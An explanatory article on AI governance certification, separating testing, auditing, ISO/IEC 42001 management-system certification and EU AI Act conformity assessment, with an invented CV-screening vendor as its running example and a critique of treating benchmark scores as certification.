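# AI governance certification: what it can establish, and why benchmark results are not certification

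## What testing, auditing, certification and accreditation each mean

In AI governance certification, an independent body examines an organisation, an AI system or a person against written requirements and formally states that the requirements are met. It is part of conformity assessment, an older and much larger field that also provides the tests, inspections and certificates for electrical goods and medical laboratories. Certification bodies began certifying AI management after December 2023, when two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation runs its work with AI.

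Companies now describe their AI as certified, audited, compliant or benchmarked. These words refer to different activities, carried out by different bodies on different things, though a reader may find them all about equally reassuring.

Take an invented vendor of software that ranks CVs for employers. Its website makes four statements: the product scored 92% on a bias benchmark, it was independently audited, the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the product carries a CE mark. For the score, the vendor's own engineers ran one version of the software on a fixed set of paired CVs, identical except for the candidate's name, and counted the pairs that it ranked alike. For the audit, a consultancy that the vendor hired read documents, checked samples and wrote up its findings against criteria the two had agreed. For the certificate, a certification body examined the company's policies,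 roles, risk assessments and records. It did not decide whether the software ranks people fairly. The CE mark the vendor put on the product itself, and with it the vendor declares that the product meets the EU laws that call for the mark. (For some products an outside assessor, called a notified body, has to examine the product first.)

All four statements can be true, and an employer who has read them may still not know whether the software treats applicants fairly.

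### The vocabulary

ISO/IEC 17000 defines the field's terms, and ISO/IEC (2020) issued the current edition as a corrected text in December 2020. The standard defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be almost anything, including a product, process, service, organisation, person or claim. A requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, in detail or in general terms. The demonstration can also have a negative result. The standard does not address "compliance", so it gives no fixed meaning to a vendor's claim that its AI is "compliant".

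Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure. ISO's guide *Conformity assessment* gives blood tests as its example. A laboratory may add an opinion on whether the result meets a requirement, but the test is complete without that opinion.

An inspector examines an object and also determines whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, to general ones. The guide's example is the regular check of a fire extinguisher.

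An audit is the process of gathering information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements. Someone must set those requirements before the audit begins so that the auditor knows what information to collect. A consultant's impressions after a month with a company's AI team may be useful, but they are not an audit in this sense.

Tests, inspections and audits produce evidence, but certification requires further steps. In ISO/IEC 17000 these are a review of whether the evidence was suitable and adequate, a decision on whether it shows that the requirements are met, and an attestation, which means issuing a formal statement of that decision. An attestation is called a declaration when a maker issues it for its own product, and certification when an independent body issues it. Accreditation is also an independent attestation, in this case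 that an organisation that tests, inspects or certifies is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

The statement is meant to convey assurance but is not by itself a legal or contractual guarantee. The issuing body may have to repeat some of its checks to keep the statement valid, which the standard calls surveillance. The body can suspend or withdraw the statement if the object no longer meets the requirements.

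### Makers, customers and third parties

The same test can be much more or less convincing depending on who runs it. ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes first-party assessment, by whoever provides or is the object being assessed; second-party assessment, by someone with a user's interest in the object; and third-party assessment, by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. An employer that tries the CV software on last year's applicants before buying it is doing second-party assessment. Under the standard's examples, a regulator acting to protect consumers is too.

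An audit is first-party when the auditor acts on the company's behalf and under its control, even if the auditor is an external consultant. So if the invented vendor could decide what the consultancy looked at and how it reported, the audit behind its "independently audited" claim was first-party.

The term "self-certification" has a similar problem. It appears in discussion of the EU AI Act and in the title of *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), but in the ISO vocabulary it is close to a contradiction, since certification by definition comes from a third party. A provider's statement about its own system is a declaration. A declaration can still have value, because the provider knows the system best and may face penalties for a false statement, but nobody outside the provider has checked it.

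The word "inspected" also doesn't show how independent the inspector was. European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*, a notice from the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, reports that the 2026 standard for inspection bodies cuts their independence categories from three to two, Type A and "non-A". A buyer therefore has to ask which type of body did the inspection.

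### Management systems, products and people

CSIRO's *RAI Certification*, an entry in the Australian research agency's catalogue of responsible-AI practices, lists AI systems, components, development processes, developers, operators and whole organisations as things that can be certified. The international standards for certification bodies group the things that can be certified into three categories, with separate rules for each.

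The first rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, covers management systems, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to direct some activity. According to ISO/IEC (2015), a management system certificate demonstrates that the system conforms to specified requirements, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. The organisation sets its own policy and objectives, within the requirements of the management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are of this kind, and a supplementary rulebook, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets extra requirements for the bodies that issue them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate attests a documented, audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

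Certifiers have enforced the distinction between a certified management system and a certified product since long before AI. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) addresses whether a producer with a certified management system may say so on a tomato can or a milk bottle. The certification mark may not appear on packaging in direct contact with the product, but a written statement may, provided that it refers to the management system and not to the product. TÜV Rheinland's *MDSAP General Conditions and Procedural Guidelines*, the German certifier's terms for a medical-device audit programme, likewise forbid clients to refer to a management-system certificate in a way that implies a certified product. By the same logic, the invented vendor may write that it has a certified AI management system, but it would be false to describe its product as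 "certified CV-screening software" on the basis of that certificate.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers the certification of products, processes and services, and software counts as a product. Most people probably imagine this type of certificate when they hear that an AI system "is certified". It requires a certification scheme, which *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (Kunz, Haas et al., 2026) describes as a set of requirements together with a procedure for certifying against them. Schemes vary considerably in how thorough they are. Some combine initial tests with an assessment of the supplier's quality system, and later take samples from the production line and the open market (ISO/IEC, 2012). Others only test a specimen of the type. The scope of a product certificate therefore has to identify the product, the scheme, and the standard with its date of publication. A revision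 of ISO/IEC 17065 was still a draft in autumn 2026, when the German standards institute had it open for comment until 28 October (DIN, 2026).

Finally, people can be certified. ISO/IEC 17024 governs bodies that certify people as competent for specific jobs or roles. The edition reissued in March 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026) adds requirements for certifiers that use AI in their own certification process. If a vendor employs three certified AI auditors, their certificates are evidence of those three people's competence, but they don't certify the software the auditors work on or the company.

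### From accreditation body to certificate

The common phrase "ISO certified" is misleading because ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. The certification body, usually a private firm, issues the certificate under its own name and logo and, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, is responsible for it.

Anyone can set up as a certification body, so accreditation bodies assess whether certifiers are competent and impartial for a given type of work. The certifier in turn assesses the organisation. For example, IAS (2026), an American accreditation body, attests that G-CERTI, a certification body in Seoul, meets ISO/IEC 17021-1. The accreditation is effective from 17 February 2026 and runs on a four-year cycle that depends on periodic assessments. It covers only the services in its stated scope, so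 anyone relying on an accredited AI management certificate should check that the certifier's accreditation covers AI management and not just, say, quality management.

Accreditation bodies also have a level above them. In the EU, the definition in Regulation 765/2008, which European Accreditation reproduces, allows only a national accreditation body to grant accreditation. Internationally, the Global Accreditation Cooperation has replaced two earlier associations, IAF and ILAC, and brings accreditation bodies into one framework so that a certificate issued in one country can count in another.

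None of this is generally compulsory. ISO advises buyers to check for accreditation but says that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. The main public database, CertSearch, holds only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*. A certificate missing from it may therefore be unaccredited rather than fake, and buyers can ask the certification body named on the document.

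Accreditation is evidence about the certifier. An accreditation body does not reassess whether the hypothetical vendor deserved its certificate. If the certificate covers only the vendor's management system, accrediting the certifier does not make the certificate evidence that the software is fair.

### Five questions for any claim

The definitions yield a short set of questions that work on any statement of this type:

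1. What object did someone assess?
2. Against which requirement?
3. On what evidence?
4. Who decided that the evidence was enough?
5. For what scope and period does the decision hold?

For the CV vendor the answers come out as follows.

| Claim | Object | Requirement | Evidence | Decision | Scope and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% on a bias benchmark | One version of the software | None stated | Scores on a fixed set of paired CVs | Nobody's | That version, on those CVs, when tested |
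| Independently audited | Whatever the audit agreement names | Criteria agreed with the consultancy | Documents and samples | None; the consultancy reports findings | The parts and dates the audit covered |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001 | An audit of policies, records and practice | The certification body's | The activities on the certificate, until it expires or the body withdraws it |
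| CE mark | The product | The EU laws that call for the mark | The vendor's technical documentation | The vendor's, for some products after a notified body's assessment | The product as assessed, for its intended use |

AI strains the older system most in the last column, because a vendor can replace a model overnight. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every independent finding on an AI tool record the version, the permitted and excluded uses, the operating environment, the people affected and whatever the evaluators left out. It also says that evaluators should look again when the developer updates the model, and that a finding should not automatically carry over to a different workflow, population or jurisdiction. In the paper's example, one AI model may both screen job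 applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening warrants an independent evaluation, but a certificate for "the model" would not distinguish between the two uses.

### Where a benchmark fits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to measure and compare AI models or systems. In ISO terms, running one is testing. The results provide evidence about the system, and a report of them can describe the test conditions. The report also identifies what was tested if it gives the exact version and settings. It does not normally include a requirement or anyone's decision that the system meets one.

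Suppose a standard for hiring software said that a change of name may alter the ranking in at most 10% of paired CVs. The vendor's 92% would pass, because the ranking changed in only 8% of pairs. With a limit of 5%, the same score would fail. The benchmark result provides no basis for choosing between the two limits. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates these roles, using fairness as an example. A law requires systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, an assessment procedure sets out how to check it, tools and metrics are used to measure it, and certification confirms that the system meets the criteria. A benchmark belongs with the tools and metrics, so without a standard there is no requirement to compare its score against.

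Guidance for the people who run such tests is similarly limited. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST observed in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were only beginning to emerge.

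The word "benchmark" causes confusion because in computer security it can also mean a catalogue of required settings, such as the CIS Benchmarks. Kunz and colleagues class these among documents that may involve no external audit and no certificate. Such a benchmark states requirements but contains no evidence that any given system meets them.

### The main disagreements

People who accept these definitions still disagree about which of these activities to rely on. Some would certify the organisation, because they think good management carries over from one system to the next. The EU AI Act instead legally requires an assessment of each high-risk system. Others want the certificate to state measured performance. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), for example, proposes a statistical bound on a system's risk that a re-test can confirm or refute, but acknowledges that such a certificate is only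 as meaningful as its threshold. Sceptics doubt that current tests and audits can support the safety claims that companies base on them.

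## The case for certifying how an organisation manages AI

An employer who buys CV-screening software can watch it rank applicants but cannot see how the vendor made it. Only people at the vendor know whether anyone checked the training data, tested the software on older applicants or read the last customer's complaints. The vendor's website may not help the employer find out, because a careless vendor can make much the same claims there as a careful one.

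In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for used cars to show how good sellers can be driven out when buyers can't judge quality. In an invented example, a careful vendor spends €120 per licence and a careless one spends €60. Employers would pay €150 for the careful vendor's product and €80 for the other if they could tell them apart. They can't, so if half the vendors are careless, employers offer the average, €115. The careful vendor loses €5 on every licence and either leaves the market or stops being careful. Employers who realise this will offer only €80.

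A trustworthy certificate would fix this market. If certification adds €10 to the careful vendor's costs and lets it charge €150, the vendor earns €20 per licence. But this works only if careless vendors can't get the same certificate cheaply. Certification would let a careless vendor charge €70 more, so if €20 worth of well-drafted paperwork is enough to pass the audit, the vendor will buy it. Employers will then have no reason to pay more for certified products.

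*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to AI and finds the same problem among investors. It cites a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more doesn't solve the problem, because a firm that publicly documents its product's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and to anyone who might sue, while a firm that publishes little avoids that risk. Certification has an advantage over disclosure here because an auditor can read the same documents in confidence, though outsiders then have to trust the auditor.

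### Two conditions for a useful certificate

In *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues draw on management research to work out when certification succeeds. They distinguish two kinds of hidden property. Outsiders can detect a "credence" attribute, such as bias, only through repeated observation or at great cost. They can't detect a "Potemkin" attribute, such as whether the developer tested the system rigorously before releasing it, without inside information.

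This distinction is probably the best argument for certifying the organisation. Enough testing of the CV software might reveal that it is biased, but someone would have to inspect the vendor to learn whether anyone there is responsible for looking for bias in the next version. Management practices may also outlast any particular model, so Cihon and colleagues advise certification schemes to emphasise lasting governance issues and to update the technical criteria as AI changes.

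They set two conditions. The organisation must actually carry out the certified practice, which they call symbol-substance coupling, and the practice must achieve the scheme's intended aim, which they call means-ends coupling. The vendor that buys €20 worth of paperwork fails the first condition. A vendor that holds a monthly fairness meeting where nobody looks at any data meets the first but fails the second.

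Some evidence suggests that both conditions can hold. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, which found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place and that companies with those practices had better environmental performance. Research on the ISO 9000 quality standards points the same way. But these are correlations, and some studies found that firms with higher revenues adopt certified practices more thoroughly, so part of the effect may come from the kind of firm that seeks a certificate. An equivalent study for AI would have to follow certified and uncertified developers for several years, and ISO/IEC 42001 has existed only since December 2023.

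Cihon and colleagues also used their own judgement to rate four kinds of AI certification. Independent certification of organisations scored high on the first condition, because auditors already have well-tested methods for it, and medium on the second, because general criteria may not fit a particular organisation. Self-certification of AI systems scored low on the first condition and medium on the second.

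### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard contain the requirements. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks them down into 159 questions for an auditor. For the CV vendor, the clauses would mean roughly the following.

- Clause 4, context: the vendor works out its role (developer, provider, user or several of these), who has a stake in its AI, and where its management system begins and ends.
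- Clause 5, leadership: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6, planning: the vendor sets objectives, assesses its AI risks, chooses how to treat them, and defines how it will assess the effects of its software on applicants and on society.
- Clause 7, support: it provides money and competent staff, settles who communicates what to whom, and keeps records.
- Clause 8, operation: it carries out the risk and impact assessments on its actual software, applies the treatments, and repeats the work at intervals or when something significant changes.
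- Clause 9, performance evaluation: it monitors results, audits itself, and has top management review the whole system.
- Clause 10, improvement: it corrects failures and deals with their causes.

Most of these clauses require the vendor to make a decision and act on it. None limits how often a change of name may alter a ranking. If the vendor decides that 10% of cases is tolerable, the auditor can ask how the vendor assessed that risk, who approved it and whether the software stays within the limit, but the standard sets no threshold that would make 10% too high.

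Annex A adds a reference list of controls on subjects such as data governance and suppliers. *ISO/IEC 42001*, an anonymous online summary on ai-era.pages.dev, counts 38 of them. The vendor compares its own risk treatments with this list and writes a statement of applicability, which records the controls it applies and its reasons for leaving out others. For example, a vendor that buys all its models might justify leaving out some controls on model development. Two certified companies can therefore have rather different controls, and a buyer who sees only the certificates won't know this.

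The company also proposes the scope. *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), from the British certification body ISOQAR, includes a sample scope for a business that acts only as a user of AI on a cloud platform. Such a certificate might be sound, but it would be no evidence about how anyone developed the AI. But the certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers connections to anything outside the scope.

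### The audit and the years after it

The general rules for the audit come from ISO/IEC 17021-1. India's accreditation board, NABCB, assesses certifiers using a checklist called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which lists these rules alongside those added for AI.

An initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the vendor's documents to understand how it has designed its management system and to judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they use interviews, observation and records to check whether the vendor works that way, including whether it keeps to its own policies, objectives and procedures.

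The auditors can't examine everything, so they take samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. At the CV vendor, they might follow three software releases from risk assessment to launch and skip the other nine. Where the vendor doesn't meet a requirement, they record a major or minor nonconformity. Before granting the certificate, the certification body must verify that the vendor has corrected every major nonconformity, but for minor ones it only needs to accept the vendor's plan to correct them. People who did not carry out the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

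The certificate normally runs for three years. If the certifier grants it in March 2027, the first surveillance audit must take place by March 2028 and another in 2029. These audits are on-site but don't have to cover the full system. A recertification audit, which must cover the full system, has to take place before the certificate expires in March 2030. Between audits, the certifier may visit at short notice to investigate complaints. It must suspend the certificate if the management system seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, or if the client refuses the regular audits.

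Cihon and colleagues recommend going further, with continuous assessment and independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. ISO auditors do interview and observe, but the client wrote much of what they examine, and one visit a year is not continuous assessment for a vendor that ships a new model every two months. The client must report without delay any changes that could affect its management system. The rules give changes of ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes as examples, but do not mention new models.

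A supporter of management certification could reply that this is how it should be, because the auditors checked the vendor's procedure for testing and releasing models, which is supposed to stay the same while the models change. That is a good reply as long as the procedure suits the new model. A vendor that moves from ranking CVs to running autonomous interview agents may need quite different tests, and until the next audit only its own staff will judge whether it has them.

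Another recommendation is that failing an assessment should have consequences for the applicant, such as damage to its reputation. The ISO rules are weak on this point. A certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a given certificate is in force, but it treats most of what it learns about a client as confidential, so a vendor that fails stage 2 can probably try again without its customers hearing about it.

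### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of certifiers

The case for an outside check assumes that the checker understands AI and has no reason to be lenient. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (July 2025), contains the rules meant to ensure this for AI management.

An auditor must have worked full-time in IT or data protection for at least four years, and on something related to AI for at least one. The auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent auditing experience, either ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years. The team as a whole must know the Annex A controls, risk and impact assessment, data quality and bias. It must also be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that should have prevented it.

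One year of AI-related work is a modest requirement for someone who will question the staff of a leading AI developer, though the certifier can send technical experts with the auditors. Team leaders should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 three information-security audits are enough.

Certifiers compete on price, and an easy way to lower it is to shorten the audit. An annex to ISO/IEC 42006 therefore prescribes how to calculate audit time. The certifier may divide the total among the team but not reduce it, and must add time as needed to evaluate how the client has corrected each nonconformity.

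Certifiers may not advise the companies they certify on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. They also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if the audits are called "inspections" or "assessments". They may visit a client beforehand, but only to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. In practice, such a visit can be hard to distinguish from advice. For example, BSI (2025), the British standards institution and also a certifier, offers companies a "voluntary and advisory" assessment of their scope and readiness before the formal process begins.

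Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show, and then decides whether it can audit adequately without that information. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants suitable access. A valid certificate may therefore rest on an audit in which nobody outside the company saw the code or the training data.

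The certificate must identify the client, the standard, the scope, the dates and the certifier. ISO/IEC 42006 adds two items that a buyer should look for: the version of the statement of applicability on which the certification is based, and a notice that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

### Who holds certificates in 2026

In August 2026, Anda Bologa wrote for the policy think tank CEPA that AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and called the standard AI's "first global trust mark".

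OpenAI's own pages don't support its place on the list. *Product compliance status* (2026), dated 28 July, shows which of OpenAI's enterprise products fall under SOC 2, an audit of how a service company protects customers' data, and under ISO standards for security and privacy management. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards. Neither page mentions ISO/IEC 42001. A third-party tracker, stackposture.pages.dev, marked an OpenAI certificate as verified in June 2026, so the company may hold one that it doesn't advertise, but that would be unusual. A mix-up with Microsoft is also possible, because one of Microsoft's certificates covers its management of the OpenAI models it offers on its Azure cloud. That certificate is not evidence about OpenAI's own management of the models.

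The other certificates differ a good deal in what they cover. Microsoft obtained the one just mentioned for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot, and a separate one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its Business Chat. A certifier called Mastermind issued the separate one, according to Microsoft (2025). IBM's certificate covers the management system of its Granite language models (Gauthier and Leist, *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*). AWS refers customers to the list of services on its certificate. Oracle certified its "AI services portfolio" (Menhinick and Faini, 2026, *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers*). Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and named the certifier, Schellman, and the American accreditation body behind it, which makes the claim easier to check than most.

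Nobody seems to have a reliable worldwide count of certified organisations. LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group, puts the number at fewer than 400 but gives no source. Accredited certification is still spreading. According to CEPA, the UK's accreditation body accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, BSI, in January 2026.

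### Reading a scope statement

ServiceNow, which sells software for running a company's internal services, states the scope of its AI management certificate in a footnote. The certificate covers the management system that supports "ServiceNow AI", including agents and tools built on the company's own models and on other companies' models. It applies to ServiceNow as both an AI producer and an AI provider, and is based on version 1.0 of the statement of applicability, dated 22 August 2025.

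This is a fairly generous scope, and clearer than most announcements. Even so, a lot lies outside it:

- ServiceNow's own use of AI, for example to screen its job applicants, because the certificate doesn't cover it as an AI user.
- The way outside suppliers trained the models that ServiceNow builds on. Its management system should deal with the risk of relying on them, but the auditors did not audit the suppliers.
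- Whatever customers do with the agents after they have connected them to their own data and given them permissions.
- The performance of any particular agent.

The footnote also lists no agents or versions. A customer who wants to buy an agent that ServiceNow launched in 2026 would have to ask whether the company runs it under the certified system, and whether a later statement of applicability has replaced version 1.0.

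### What follows from a certificate

If the certifier did its job, a buyer can conclude that the organisation had a working system for managing AI within the stated scope, that auditors checked a sample of it, and that it met the standard. The organisation is therefore much less likely to have no one responsible for AI risk, to keep no records, or to have never considered who might be harmed.

Certifying how an organisation manages AI does not establish that a given model is accurate, fair or safe, or that the organisation obeys the law. Under the general rules, a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". *Information technology* (2026), from the Slovenian standards institute SIST, shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European standard too, but a different standard, EN 18286, supports the AI Act's duties on quality management.

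Companies regularly overstate what certification shows. Microsoft wrote that certification demonstrates that its Azure models "are validated by an independent third party", but the auditors assessed how Microsoft manages AI, not the models. Aventra's press release promises that clients can skip vendor reviews lasting several months "on day one". However, the certificate is evidence about Aventra's general procedures and doesn't answer a client's questions about a specific product in its own business. It could reasonably shorten such a review, for instance by replacing the questions about whether Aventra has an AI policy, a risk process and an incident procedure.

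An example from Surve and colleagues shows how much a finding of conformity can leave unsettled. They wrote policies, risk registers and monitoring records for Meridian Robotics, a fictional maker and operator of autonomous mobile robots, then checked them against their 159 audit questions. The evidence met the requirement for 143 of the questions (89.9%).

They also scored the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on several dimensions. An entry reached their "High" assurance level if it averaged at least 2.5 across monitoring, improvement and coordination between the parts of the system. Of the 143 conforming entries, 49 (34.3%) reached that level.

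Both percentages are based on evidence that Surve and colleagues wrote, not on measurements of real companies. They also chose the dimensions and set the threshold, and the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under four other ways of calculating the level. They did not test whether a second assessor would give the same scores. Meridian does not represent a certified company, because the audit also found seven major nonconformities, which it would have to correct before any certifier could approve it.

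The example is still useful for its details. Meridian had thorough safety procedures for its emergency stops, but it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service and had not defined how people should oversee the robots. It had also left the network that carries stop commands to the robots outside the scope of its management system. A careful auditor should catch that last omission, but a buyer would have to read the scope to notice it.

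### The objection that process is not outcome

Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept most of the lemons argument but think that existing instruments certify the wrong thing. They argue that nobody would trust a car merely because its maker followed good procedures. People also rely on tests of the car and on records of what happens once it is on the road. Papakonstantinou and colleagues likewise call AI "trustworthy" only if someone independent can verify its real effects on people.

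To support this, the paper compares ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, a safety benchmark called HELM Safety, and the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label. It describes eight dimensions, though its table has seven columns, and scores each instrument "strong", "partial" or "none" on each. ISO/IEC 42001 scores "strong" on assurance and on coverage of the system's life cycle but "none" on impact, and no instrument scores "strong" on impact. The paper concludes that a company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the main American risk framework and still sell a product that benefits nobody.

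That conclusion seems right. The "none" given to ISO/IEC 42001 as a market signal is harder to accept, since large companies advertise their certificates and CEPA reports that nervous corporate customers value them. A better criticism would be that a certificate separates holders from non-holders but doesn't help a buyer choose among the holders once most big suppliers have one.

The proposed alternative is a tiered certificate. A company could reach the lowest tier with evidence that many responsible firms already have, such as test results, monitoring logs and incident records. Higher tiers would require progressively stronger evidence that the deployed system benefits people. The tiers are modelled on LEED, which grades green buildings on four levels, and on medicine, which ranks randomised trials above observational studies and observational studies above expert opinion. An institution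 without ties to the AI industry would assess the evidence, and the affected communities would help define what counts as a benefit.

The CV software is a fair test of this because it has obvious outcomes. Employers are best placed to measure them, because they know whom they interviewed and hired. The vendor may never see those records. An independent assessor would need access to them at many employers. It would also need data on age or ethnicity, which some employers don't collect and others may not be free to share. The paper doesn't say who would pay for the assessment. If the vendor pays, the assessor has the same conflict of interest as any other certifier paid by the organisation it assesses.

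How beneficial the software seems also depends on the baseline. It may look very good compared with recruiters who favour young applicants, but add nothing to a simple rule such as interviewing everyone who has the required qualification. Employers and applicants may also disagree about which result counts as a benefit, because the software could halve the cost of hiring while leaving applicants no better off. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want shared metrics for such questions but don't supply them.

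The hardest part is attributing a change in outcomes to the software. If an employer interviews more people over 50 after installing it, the cause could be a new job advert, a new head of recruitment or a change in who applies. The cleanest solution is to assign applicants at random to the software or to the recruiters. If the recruiters invite 10% of older applicants and the software would invite 12%, the employer would need about 3,800 older applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few employers have that many. Finding out whether the people hired did well in the job takes perhaps another year, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced the model.

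Papakonstantinou and colleagues defend their proposal as practical because leading developers already produce plenty of evidence, which only needs standardising and checking. But the evidence they list is mainly tests, logs and incident records, and they also argue that current evaluation measures a model's outputs and harms avoided instead of real benefits. Existing evidence might therefore be enough for the lowest tier. The higher tiers, which are the new part of the proposal, would need studies that in most cases nobody has done.

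Outcome certification looks most practical where results can be counted quickly, a comparison group is available and the system stays the same long enough to study. It can't help a new product's first customers, because the product has no outcomes yet, and it would be wrong to wait for rare and severe harms to occur. In those cases, the only evidence available is test results and information about how the developer works.

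The two approaches can be partly combined. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its systems' effects on people and to monitor performance, so a large buyer could ask a certified vendor for those records and insist that they include outcomes for actual applicants. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a product certification scheme to incorporate a management-system certificate, so the product's assessors can spend their time on the software instead of reassessing the vendor's procedures.

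## The case for assessing each high-risk system under law

A careless vendor can do without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Some employers may then refuse to buy its software, but the job applicants whom the software ranks have no say in the purchase. The EU AI Act requires anyone who wants to sell a high-risk system to show first that it meets a set of legal requirements, as European law has long done for lifts and medical devices.

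The case for assessing each high-risk system is that a company can manage AI well in general and still release one bad product, and applicants only encounter the product. The Act's main duties therefore apply to a particular system and its intended purpose. The intended purpose includes the uses that the provider names in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. If the invented CV vendor advertises its software as a way to shortlist applicants, it can't later claim that it only meant the software to sort files.

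Each system has a named provider who is responsible for it: whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants becomes its provider, because ranking applicants is a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, under the amended Article 25 (reproduced from the official text by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). But the maker has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Many makers will probably write that into their terms, and the employer would then have to prove things about a model it knows very little about.

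Authorities can also take a system off the market. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall can require the provider to take back or disable systems that customers already use. A certification body can only withdraw its certificate, and the company may then keep selling the system. Under Article 82, an authority can demand changes to a system that meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

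### What the provider has to show

A system is high-risk under the Act if EU product law requires an outside assessment of it, or of a product in which it is a safety component. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services. Providers can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The CV vendor can't make this argument, because its software profiles people and the Act treats every listed system that does so as high-risk.

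Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system. The vendor must identify the foreseeable risks to applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep doing this throughout the software's life (Article 9). Its data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and it must examine them for bias (Article 10). It must write technical documentation before launch (Article 11) and make the software log events automatically (Article 12). The instructions must tell employers how accurate the software is and when it may fail (Article 13). Recruiters must be able to understand the software's limits, overrule it and stop it (Article 14). The software must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

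Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended some details of the AI Act in July 2026. Testing for ethnic bias often requires data on ethnicity, which EU law generally forbids companies to process. A new Article 4a allows this processing when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. The article replaces and widens an earlier exception. The vendor must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

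Unlike most of ISO/IEC 42001, these requirements concern the software itself, but they contain hardly any numbers. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. So the vendor sets its own limit on how often a change of name may alter the ranking, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. An authority can challenge that limit as inappropriate, but it can't cite a figure in the Act that the vendor has exceeded.

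### Who carries out the assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III to assess their own compliance through "internal control". This includes the CV vendor, which falls under point 4, employment. Of the Annex III categories, only point 1, biometrics, can require a notified body. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure in the law for that product.

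| System | Procedure | Outside assessor | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice | Internal control (Annex VI) | None | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements | Provider chooses Annex VI or VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
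| Biometrics, if standards are missing or the provider applied them only in part | Annex VII | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I | The product law's own procedure, with AI requirements added | Depends on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

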